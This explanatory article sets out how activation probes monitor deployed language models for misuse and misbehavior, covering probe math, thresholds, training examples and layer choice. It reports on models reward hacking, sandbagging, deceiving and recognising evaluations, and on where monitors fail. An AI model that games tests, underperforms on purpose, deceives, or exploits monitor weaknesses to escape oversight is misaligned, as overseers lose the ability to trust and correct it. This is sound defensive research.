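# Where and how to read activations when monitoring deployed AI models for misbehavior

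## What an activation monitor is

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model works, and raises an alarm when those states indicate misuse by a user or misbehavior by the model. The more familiar text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), text monitors can be precise and can check a response before the user receives it, but each check requires another run of a large model. An activation monitor reuses calculations that the first model has already done. Three developers report running activation monitors on their own models: Google DeepMind on Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), Anthropic on Claude (*Next-generation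 Constitutional Classifiers*), and OpenAI on its internal traffic (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. "Unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". A token's place in the text is its token position. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, which the model passes through a fixed series of steps called layers. At each position, a layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result and adds it to the list. The list stays the same length throughout, typically several thousand numbers. An activation is this list for one token at one layer.

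After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Tokens from the user's request and the model's response therefore go through the same layers, and both produce activations.

Layers mix in information from earlier tokens but never later ones, so the activation at position 200 depends only on tokens 1 to 200. The same token therefore has different activations in different texts. For example, the activations at the full stop after a request for a phishing email differ from those at the full stop after a request for a soup recipe, which is why even the activations at a punctuation mark can be useful for monitoring.

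The activations form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. A model with 60 layers that has processed 10,000 tokens has filled 600,000 cells. If each cell holds 5,000 numbers, the grid holds three billion, far more than a classifier that runs on little compute could use, so the monitor's designer has to choose which cells to read. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model, at every token of the prompt. Alfano and colleagues' monitor reads a chosen set of layers at every token and joins the lists of numbers from those layers end to end. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library in which the designer writes a short specification that names the layers and token positions to capture and the classifier that receives them.

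### The simplest probe

The classifier itself is called a probe. In its simplest form it takes one activation, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and adds up the results:

s = w·x + b

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into the score p, which lies between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, large positive totals give scores near 1, and large negative totals give scores near 0. A higher score means the activation is more suspicious.

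Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and a probe had weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For the activation (1.5, 0.5, 2), the total is 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5, and the score is 0.92. For the activation (0.2, 1.0, 0.4), the total is −1.4, and the score is 0.20. A real probe does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers call this a linear probe. It can work only if the model represents the property more or less along one direction.

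The weights come from labeled examples, by a standard statistical method called logistic regression. The developer collects texts, labels each one 1 if it shows the target property and 0 if it does not, runs them all through the model and saves the activations. The fitting procedure then looks for the w and b that make the average of the following penalty as small as possible, where y is the label:

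loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The penalty is small when the score agrees with the label and grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. In the example above, the penalty for a score of 0.92 is 0.08 if the text was harmful and 2.58 if it was harmless. To reduce the penalty, the training procedure adds a small multiple of (y − p)x to w for each example. A harmful example that scored only 0.2 moves the weights toward its activation by a factor of 0.8, while a harmless example with the same score moves them away by a factor of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues go through their whole training set 1,000 times in this way. The monitored model does not change. Because the labels are the only information about harm in training, the probe learns whatever separates the two groups of texts, including accidental differences in topic or formatting.

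More elaborate probes also end in a weighted sum and a sigmoid. Alfano and colleagues built one such probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and carries a memory from token to token. They plot its score over 19 consecutive tokens of one harmful request, where it starts near zero and climbs. The monitor flags the transcript at the first token whose score passes a preset limit.

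### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

That limit, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, is called the threshold. Once it is set, every case falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that raise no alarm, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Many papers instead report the detection rate, which is the remaining 90%. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which in this table is 20 out of 110, or 18%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate, so neither figure means much without the other.

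Researchers often want to compare probes before anyone has picked a threshold. For this they use AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ the score of a harmless one, and a tie counts as half a win. Take three harmful texts with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless texts with scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That gives twelve pairs. The harmful text has the higher score in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC describes a ranking and contains no threshold, which makes it a poor guide to how a monitor's alarms will behave.

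### Misuse by users and misbehavior by models

Developers use activation monitors for two jobs that have less in common than the shared machinery suggests.

One use of activation monitors is to catch people who want harmful help, such as with attacking a computer network or making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Catching these requests is hard because they can look very much like legitimate ones. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case because someone defending a network asks many of the same questions as someone breaking into it, and ordinary programming questions are similar too.

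The other job is to catch the model itself when it deceives, cheats or exceeds its instructions, which it may do even when the user's request is innocent. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can reveal mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. A common case is reward hacking, in which a model passes the test for a task without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire report finding it in 50 to 96% of task attempts, depending on which of three capable open models and three benchmarks they used. They also trained probes to detect it.

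OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists misuse and misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend, as separate risks to guard against in deployment. The distinction also makes sense for someone building a monitor. A written policy can spell out which kinds of help are forbidden, and much of the evidence of misuse is in the request. But whether a model misbehaved when it deleted a file depends on what the user had told it to do, and perhaps on why the model deleted it. Examples of misbehavior are much harder to collect and label, and the success of a misuse probe is not evidence that a misbehavior probe will work.

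### What activations can add to text

The most obvious reason to read activations is cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a language model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost of running the model. A probe adds only its own computation, because it reads activations the model has already computed to produce its response.

Text monitors rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, including the completeness of this reasoning.

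In a strict sense, activations hold no information that the text lacks, because the model computes each activation from the text it has seen by a fixed procedure. Gao gives a short proof. Let O be everything observable up to the moment of reading, A the activation and Y the property that the monitor is meant to detect. Since A = f(O), where f is the model with its weights frozen, anyone who has O and f can work out A exactly. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that A adds no information about Y once O is known. Any rule that a probe applies to A can also be applied to O by first computing A. The best possible reader of the text is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible probe.

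The proof seems sound, but it depends on two conditions. First, O must include everything that went into the activation. A text monitor that never receives the developer's hidden instructions or a tool's output has less information than a probe. Second, the text monitor must be able to use any rule, including one that contains a full copy of the monitored model. Practical text classifiers are more limited, so a probe can benefit from a more convenient representation. A telephone directory sorted by number has the same entries as an alphabetical one, but it lets you find the owner of a number in seconds. Similarly, a model may already have connected a remark early in a conversation with a much later request, and represented the result in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

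The evidence on how much this convenience is worth is mixed. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, and it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. Their probe was trained on over a million labeled passages, so some of that lead may come from the training data rather than from the activations. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier each catch things the other misses, but this would be expected of two imperfect monitors even if neither had access to information the other lacked. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which predictors with access to activations showed no consistent improvement over predictors with text alone.

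Oldfield and colleagues' own experiment addresses the narrower question of whether it matters that the activations come from the same run in which the model behaved well or badly. They ran each test case twice, once in neutral form and once with a nudge, either a hint from the user about the preferred answer or an instruction planted in a tool's output. The model chose between two answers with its written reasoning switched off. The monitor was given only the run with the nudge and had to predict whether the nudge had changed the answer. Some monitors were trained on activations from the original run, and others on activations that the same model computed from an altered version of the transcript: a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the same conversation with an extra system prompt in front.

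Across four open models, monitors on the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Repacking the transcript or adding a system prompt lowered AUROCs only slightly, to between 0.95 and 0.97, and the original activations never beat the strongest alternative by more than 0.014. Paraphrasing lowered AUROCs further, to between 0.87 and 0.91. The original activations helped most when a paraphrase changed the model's behavior, which is where one would expect the details of a run to matter.

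All of these monitors read activations of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether activations work better than text. It suggests that most of the useful signal remains when the model processes the same content again. This helps people building monitors, because replaying stored transcripts is much easier than capturing activations from live traffic. Alfano and colleagues built their training set by replaying recorded transcripts through Beam, including some that other models had written.

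## Defining the target behavior and the training examples

A probe learns about its target only from labeled examples, so the builder must first decide which examples count as positive. This is hard because a term like "deception" could cover a lie to a customer, a convenient omission, or a villain's lines in a story the user asked for, and a probe trained on one of these may miss another or raise false alarms on it. In a comparison of 2,000 deception probes, the wording of the instructions used to produce the training examples affected performance far more than the choice of layer or tokens.

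### Contrastive pairs

Those 2,000 probes were trained on contrastive pairs, which are pairs of examples that match in everything except the property the probe should detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, tested one training set of contrasting instructions and another of simple role-play scenarios. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried variations of the contrasting instructions in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*.

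For example, the researchers insert the sentence "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." as the model's response in two copies of a conversation, rather than having the model write it. The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one copy, and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers save the activations at the response's tokens and label the honest copy 0 and the deceptive copy 1. They leave out the last five tokens, so the response breaks off at about "The blue whale is the", before the text shows whether the statement is true.

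The words of the response are the same in both copies, so only the effect of the instruction can separate them. The training rule from the previous section shows why this helps. Write the deceptive copy's activation as c + d and the honest copy's as c + h, where c is everything the two share, such as topic and grammar. If both currently score 0.5, the training step moves the weights in the direction

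0.5(c + d) − 0.5(c + h) = 0.5(d − h)

and the shared part cancels. What remains is the difference between being told to deceive and being told to be honest. That isn't quite deception, since the model in this example never lied to anyone. Whether the probe will catch real lies depends on how much they resemble the instructed kind, and so on how the builder words the instruction.

### The study of 2,000 probes

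Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts for the training data. The researchers also prepared twelve sets of training statements, most with about 200 short facts, and chose five ways of selecting response tokens and three layers. They trained 2,000 probes on different combinations of these options and measured each one's AUROC on 150 held-out responses from three deception datasets. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much the prompt pair, training statements, token selection and layer each contributed to the differences in performance.

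The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the selection of tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained.

These shares depend on what the researchers varied. They used dozens of differently worded prompts but only three layers, all from the middle or later part of the model, so the prompts had more opportunity to produce differences. The layer's share would probably have been larger if they had included a very early layer. The token factor covers which tokens the probe used, such as the first five or all but the last ten, but not whether to average their scores or take the highest, which can matter a great deal in a long transcript.

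Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on part of each of their ten test datasets and tested them on the rest. These probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that performance probably comes from quirks of each dataset, but it suggests that the activations already held most of the necessary information and that the generic training examples didn't train the probe to use it.

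### A taxonomy of deception

Sixteen of the 57 prompt pairs each target one type of deception from a taxonomy in a 1991 book on human performance. Five of them, in paraphrase:

| Type | Honest instruction | Dishonest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Be open about the basis for a claim | Hide how you know something, or omit context |
| Bluff | Express uncertainty where you have it | Sound certain when you aren't |
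| Pressure dishonesty | Tell the truth even when it is inconvenient | Give the convenient answer, even if it is wrong |
| Partial truth | Tell the whole truth | Leave out important details |
| Overt lie | State the fact as given | State the opposite |

The remaining types include white lies, evasion, forgery and hoaxes. Seven more pairs, used as controls, targeted behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking or role-play.

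The average AUROC over the ten test datasets was 0.689 with the original prompt pair and 0.797 with the best taxonomy prompt for each dataset. The gain was only 0.001 on a dataset where the original probe already scored 0.984. It was largest on a dataset where the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows. The original probe scored 0.374 on that dataset, and the probe for pressure dishonesty scored 0.697.

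An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, meaning the original probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one test case about Boeing, loyalty conflicted with truthfulness, and the model told the truth. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

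The gain from 0.689 to 0.797 is probably inflated. The researchers picked the best taxonomy prompt for each dataset based on results from that same dataset, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. One dataset has only 54 responses. A single probe they selected on held-out examples also beat the original on average, but by less.

It is also unclear how much the taxonomy itself contributed to the result. Scores from six of the sixteen probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, were highly correlated (0.84 to 0.97), so the sixteen types may correspond to only a handful of directions in the activations. Some prompts may also work because of incidental wording. All the results come from one fairly small model, in English, on conversations and questions rather than long tasks with tools. The study is good evidence that a builder should try many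 definitions of the target, but not that the 70.6% figure would hold for other models.

### When a probe learns something other than its label

A probe can also track a property that usually accompanies the one it was trained to detect. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied probes meant to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lu had four open models answer mathematics and film questions, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. Correctness and belief usually agree, but a model may, for example, wrongly answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then endorse that answer.

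On such conflicts, directions learned from correctness labels often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model believed than to right answers it rejected. Lu ran eight tests in which one of these directions was fitted on one subject and applied to the other. It showed this pattern in all eight, although it was fitted without any information about the model's beliefs. A probe like this, if deployed to catch errors, would work more like a detector of the model's confidence and would tend to miss confident mistakes.

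Aggregate accuracy does not reveal this problem as long as the two properties agree in most test cases. To find it, a builder needs examples that have one property but not the other.

### Hard negatives and Gemini's training set

In misuse detection, hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, serve this purpose. They matter more in cybersecurity than in most fields. Without them, the topic alone would separate attacks from harmless examples, and the probe would flag the professionals who defend networks. Adding defenders' questions with the label 0 puts the same topic in both classes, so the topic no longer separates them, much as in a contrastive pair.

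The hard negatives that Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini include requests to explain how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017, requests to check one's own code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security courses. Security experts selected and labeled them. A second group consists of synthetic conversations that develop like a gradual attack but never turn malicious.

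Their training set is small for a production system, with 3,175 examples:

- 1,928 short attack requests, which security experts selected and labeled
- 1,206 short harmless prompts from ordinary coding and chat traffic and from Gemini's own training data
- 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation

Attacks make up 62% of this set, although they are very rare in real traffic. The proportions are meant to teach the distinction, so the builder has to estimate the false-positive rate on separate data. Kramár and colleagues list hard negatives among their training data but don't count them separately in their breakdown of the 3,175 examples.

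The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text monitor, had rates of 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%. Both monitors did much worse on the last two sets, so the difficulty lies largely in the requests themselves. A security firm could therefore learn little from a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic about how often the monitor would interrupt its staff.

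### Synthetic conversations and soft labels

Expert labels are expensive. Having a language model write examples to order is cheaper, because each example comes with a label. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models wrote according to a constitution, a document that sets out permitted and restricted content. Half the prompts were requests for information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. They also varied the form of the prompts, for instance by translating them.

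A probe trained on synthetic data can learn patterns in the generating model's writing instead of the target behavior. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, encountered this risk when they asked GPT-4o for examples of high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The first examples relied on a few telltale words.

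They therefore generated the data in steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations with the same setting but different stakes. In one pair, a teacher finds that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's pupils lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, length and language, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages with middle scores or uncertain ratings. Finally, they removed messages dominated by words that gave away the stakes, such as "minor", which left about 8,000. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training set, so word choice was a strong clue in this data.

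McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probe, which read activations from Llama-3.3-70B, on six outside datasets: conversations with harmful requests, tool-use tasks, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and hostile prompts in several languages. Its average AUROC was about 0.92, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. The probe far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

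GPT-4o labeled the outside datasets too, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. As a check, two researchers rated each of 20 examples per dataset. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other only 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o's labels thus seem reasonable, though "high-stakes" is a vague target even for people who have spent months on it. The test sets also leave out cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which a deployed monitor would have to handle.

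Single words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not once the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes and ethical vocabulary lowered the scores of some dangerous requests, including a call for "responsible money laundering".

A probe trained on synthetic data improved substantially after further training on just 32 labeled real examples from the dataset on which it would be used. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both real and synthetic data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

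Labels can also come from a larger classifier. Its output can serve as a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces y in the training penalty. Unlike a plain 0 or 1, a soft label such as 0.6 can mark a case as borderline. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on soft labels from a text classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model. The plain labels from their synthetic data worked about as well, and using more than a quarter of the data brought no improvement. A team that already has reliable labels therefore has little reason to build a large classifier just to soften them.

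### Narrow and broad targets

The bioweapons probe has a much narrower target than the high-stakes probe. A narrow target is easier to define, and its builder can list the innocent requests that resemble it and add them as hard negatives, but it doesn't cover any other harms. A broad target covers more, but its labels are more open to dispute and it produces more false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues treat "high-stakes" as a reason to look more closely at a conversation, and a broad target suits that role better than it suits blocking a user.

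Natarajan and colleagues recommend several specialized deception probes over a universal one. Running more probes adds negligible computation but raises the false alarm rate. Ten probes that each flag 0.1% of harmless cases will together flag about 1% if their errors are independent. Since many of the taxonomy probes gave similar scores, a few well-chosen ones may catch most of what the full set would.

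### Examples the model wrote itself

Researchers call training examples on-policy if the monitored model wrote them and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. The distinction hardly matters for a monitor that reads only users' requests, because the model never writes those. It could matter a lot for detecting misbehavior, because when a model decides to deceive someone, its activations may carry traces of that decision that are missing when it merely processes deceptive text from another source. However, a well-behaved model produces few examples of its own misbehavior.

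*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) illustrates the compromise. The researchers trained probes to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, using a smaller model's answers to school mathematics problems. That model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 82% of the problems under a normal prompt and 61% when told to underperform. The labels were therefore noisy, since many "honest" transcripts contained wrong answers and most "sandbagging" transcripts contained correct ones. Examples written by the monitored models themselves would also have been flawed, because some of those models scored slightly higher when told to underperform.

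Off-policy examples can still work. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that deception probes trained on them consistently did very well at detecting small open models told to sandbag on simple tasks, while a text monitor got worse as the tasks became harder.

The deception study suggests the opposite. Its original probe, trained on inserted sentences about topics such as whales, averaged 0.689, while probes trained on the model's own responses from the test datasets were nearly perfect. But those responses came from the same scenarios as the test cases, so the gap can't be attributed only to the model having written them.

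## Choosing the layer or layers to read

After collecting labeled examples, a builder decides which layers the probe will read. The usual options are one layer near the middle of the model, a handful spread over its depth, or all layers, with their activations joined into one long list. The choice can matter more than it did in the comparison of 2,000 deception probes, which left out the early layers. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at successive layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict which of four moves the model would make in a maze. Accuracy rose from 0.70 at layer 3 to 0.82 at layer 17.

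### What different depths represent

Before the first layer runs, the list of numbers at each position encodes little more than which token is there. The early layers add local context, for instance by combining "un", "help" and "ful" into one word. A probe on these layers mostly reads surface features, such as vocabulary, spelling and language. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final list, so the late layers increasingly prepare that prediction. In those layers, information such as whether a user is planning an attack matters mainly through its effect on the next token.

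Broader properties of a text therefore tend to be easiest to read in the middle layers. McKenzie and colleagues found that the accuracy of their high-stakes probe rose until layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and then fell slowly. The slow decline makes sense because each layer adds to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so much of what the middle layers added is still present in later layers.

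Reading from a middle layer is only a rule of thumb. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a model needs a tool for a task. Probes on the last layer beat those on the middle layer in two of six models, perhaps because a decision to call a tool affects the very next tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tests probes that distinguish test questions from ordinary use. In the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, and in Nemotron3-49B, the signal at the last token was strong only in the earliest layers.

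An early layer can also score best because its probe relies on vocabulary, which an attacker can easily change. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes probes for harm implied in instructions to robots. A search over all layers favored those near the input of both robot-control models, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. For one model, it chose layer 0 in four of five data splits. Layer 0 comes before the model has combined any words, so a probe there can rely only on vocabulary.

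The researchers then excluded the first quarter of the layers, a limit they set before seeing any results obtained with it. The choice of layer was still unstable. In the same robot model, the five data splits now led to layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21.

### Layers that published monitors read

Most published single-layer monitors read a layer near the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues read the layer halfway through Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 because an earlier run had favored it, although layer 30 scored slightly higher in the run they plotted. Scores varied so little between nearby layers that a difference of one layer is unlikely to matter.

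*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. The probes read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and the paper combines these layers in several ways. The simplest method trains a separate probe at each layer and averages the scores, leaving out layers where the probe fitted its training data poorly. Another joins the six activations and compresses them into a shorter list of numbers. The most elaborate uses a small neural network that learns which layers and tokens to combine.

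| Monitor | Monitored model | Target | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cyberattack requests | One, halfway |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High-stakes requests | One, layer 31 of 80 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Several open models | Known falsehoods | Six, from 30% to 90% of depth |
| Alfano and colleagues | Beam | Cyber misuse | A chosen set, joined |
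| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Help with weapons of mass destruction | All, joined |

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), they performed best when reading layer 22, which is 62% of the way through the model being read. Moving there from layer 18 raised the benchmark score by 0.025, and feeding in layers 21 to 25 together brought a gain of 0.05. An oracle is much larger than a probe, so the best depth for a probe may be different.

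### One layer or all of them

To read several layers at one token, a linear probe takes their activations end to end. If x₁ to x_L are the activations at layers 1 to L, the total becomes

s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L + b

A linear probe can read every layer at once by giving each layer its own weights, training all the weights together and adding the layers' scores. The builder then doesn't have to choose a layer, and the probe can use evidence that appears at different depths. It can also isolate what a single layer contributed, which a probe on that layer alone can't do because it reads only the running total in the residual stream. For example, if the weights are v for layer 20 and −v for layer 19, the two scores add up to v·(x₂₀ − x₁₉), where x₁₉ and x₂₀ are the activations after each layer. This sum measures only what layer 20 added to the residual stream.

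Averaging out noise probably accounts for less of the benefit than one might expect. Suppose the same signal appears in k layers, each with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two layers has correlation ρ. The average over the layers then has noise of variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging over 80 layers would reduce the noise variance from σ² to σ²/80 if the noise were independent across layers, but only to about 0.90σ² if the correlation between layers were 0.9. Neighboring layers share most of their contents, so the high correlation is more realistic, and any large gain from extra layers would have to come from information that differs between them.

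The best evidence that such a gain exists comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on different numbers of Claude Sonnet 4's layers and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to get around safeguards to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the red-teamers' writing was in the training data. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens and set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

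When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the model gave a harmful response and the probe never flagged it. Every probe that read fewer layers did worse. This comparison is more useful than one based on AUROC because all the probes had the same false-positive rate on WildChat.

The ablation covers only one model and one kind of harm. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and they note that this may understate the attack success rate. WildChat is mostly ordinary conversation, and the all-layer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

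Google has no matching result. Kramár and colleagues list not testing all-layer probes as a limitation of their work, so nobody has compared the two companies' designs directly. Their published error rates aren't comparable because Anthropic's probe is linear, reads the whole exchange and detects help with weapons of mass destruction, while Google's is a small neural network that reads only the user's input and detects cyberattacks. To settle the question, someone would have to train both versions on the same examples from the same model.

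Results from smaller studies differ. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compared joining all layers with reading only the middle or last layer. Joining all layers gave the highest AUROC in all six models, 0.024 to 0.033 above the better single layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.936 for all layers, 0.912 for the middle layer and 0.908 for the last. But the paper compared no other single layers, and a sweep might have found a better one.

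*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares probes that read all layers with probes that read a single layer at 80% of the model's depth, on two datasets related to guard models, which are classifiers for unsafe text. Linear probes did about equally well either way. A small neural network probe with 64 hidden units did better with the single layer on both datasets. This may be because a more flexible probe is more likely to fit chance patterns in the longer input.

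### Vector size and overfitting

An activation at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers. Joining all 80 layers gives 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token, and a linear probe needs one weight for each. For Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, the total is 333,312. Using the extra weights takes almost no compute compared with running the model or with alternatives such as retraining its final layer as a classifier, but learning them is harder.

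Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that don't recur in other data. A linear classifier on d numbers can fit any labels on up to d + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in some special way. For example, when d is 2, a straight line can separate any one of three points from the other two, provided the three don't lie on a line. With four points, this can fail.

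McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training messages. A probe that averages one layer's activations over each message would have 8,192 weights, about one per message, which is enough to fit even random labels perfectly. A probe that reads all 80 layers would have about 82 weights per message. A perfect score on the training data would therefore be uninformative for either probe.

All-layer probes can still work, partly because training usually discourages large weights, often by adding a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose k layers carry identical copies of a useful signal. A probe can read it from one layer with a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1, or from all k layers with weights of 1/k, for a penalty of k × (1/k)² = 1/k. The penalty therefore favors signals that persist through many layers over a chance pattern in one of them. It doesn't protect against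 a misleading clue that also persists, such as a topic that appears only in the harmful examples, so all-layer probes need hard negatives just as much as single-layer probes do.

The number of layers a team reads also affects how it organizes its work. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B's activations for 8,000 messages of 100 tokens takes up about 13 gigabytes, and all 80 layers take up about a terabyte. For a single prompt of a million tokens, the figures are 16 gigabytes and 1.3 terabytes.

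Kramár and colleagues read one layer and recommend saving activations to disk, which let them try new probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer and found that moving so much data took far longer than computing it again, so they recommend recomputing activations during training. This let them train several versions of a probe on the same fresh activations.

It makes sense for a team with a few thousand labeled examples to start with one layer, chosen by a sweep across layers. Reading every layer is better suited to a team like Anthropic that has more training data than its probe can use.

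### Running a layer sweep

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe at many depths and compares the results. A sound version goes as follows:

1. Save activations from layers spread over the whole model. McKenzie and colleagues tried every fifth layer in their two smaller models.
2. Train a probe at each of these layers, on the same examples and with the same settings.
3. Score the probes on validation data, which are labeled examples kept out of training and taken from a different source.
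4. Choose a layer from the stretch where scores are highest, and set the threshold on the same validation data.
5. Run the chosen probe once on test data that played no part in any earlier step, and report that result.

Using a different source in step 3 matters because examples from one source tend to share telltale words, which favor early layers. Kramár and colleagues took their ordinary training prompts from one Google product and their validation and test prompts from another. They also excluded coding prompts from the validation set and used only coding prompts as the ordinary short prompts in the test set. They had already fixed the layer and used this setup to choose thresholds and training runs, but it would work equally well for a layer sweep.

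Some studies choose the layer by cross-validation on the training data alone. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the training data into five parts, train the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to compare all 32 layers of a model. To reduce computation, it uses a probe that needs no fitting because its weights are the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. When layers tie, it chooses the earliest. The paper notes that McKenzie and colleagues and Apollo's deception study used trained logistic-regression probes for the same purpose.

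Cross-validation leaves the test data untouched, so it can't inflate the final result. But it selects the layer that works best on text like the training text. If a language model wrote that text, cross-validation may select a layer that picks up that model's writing habits.

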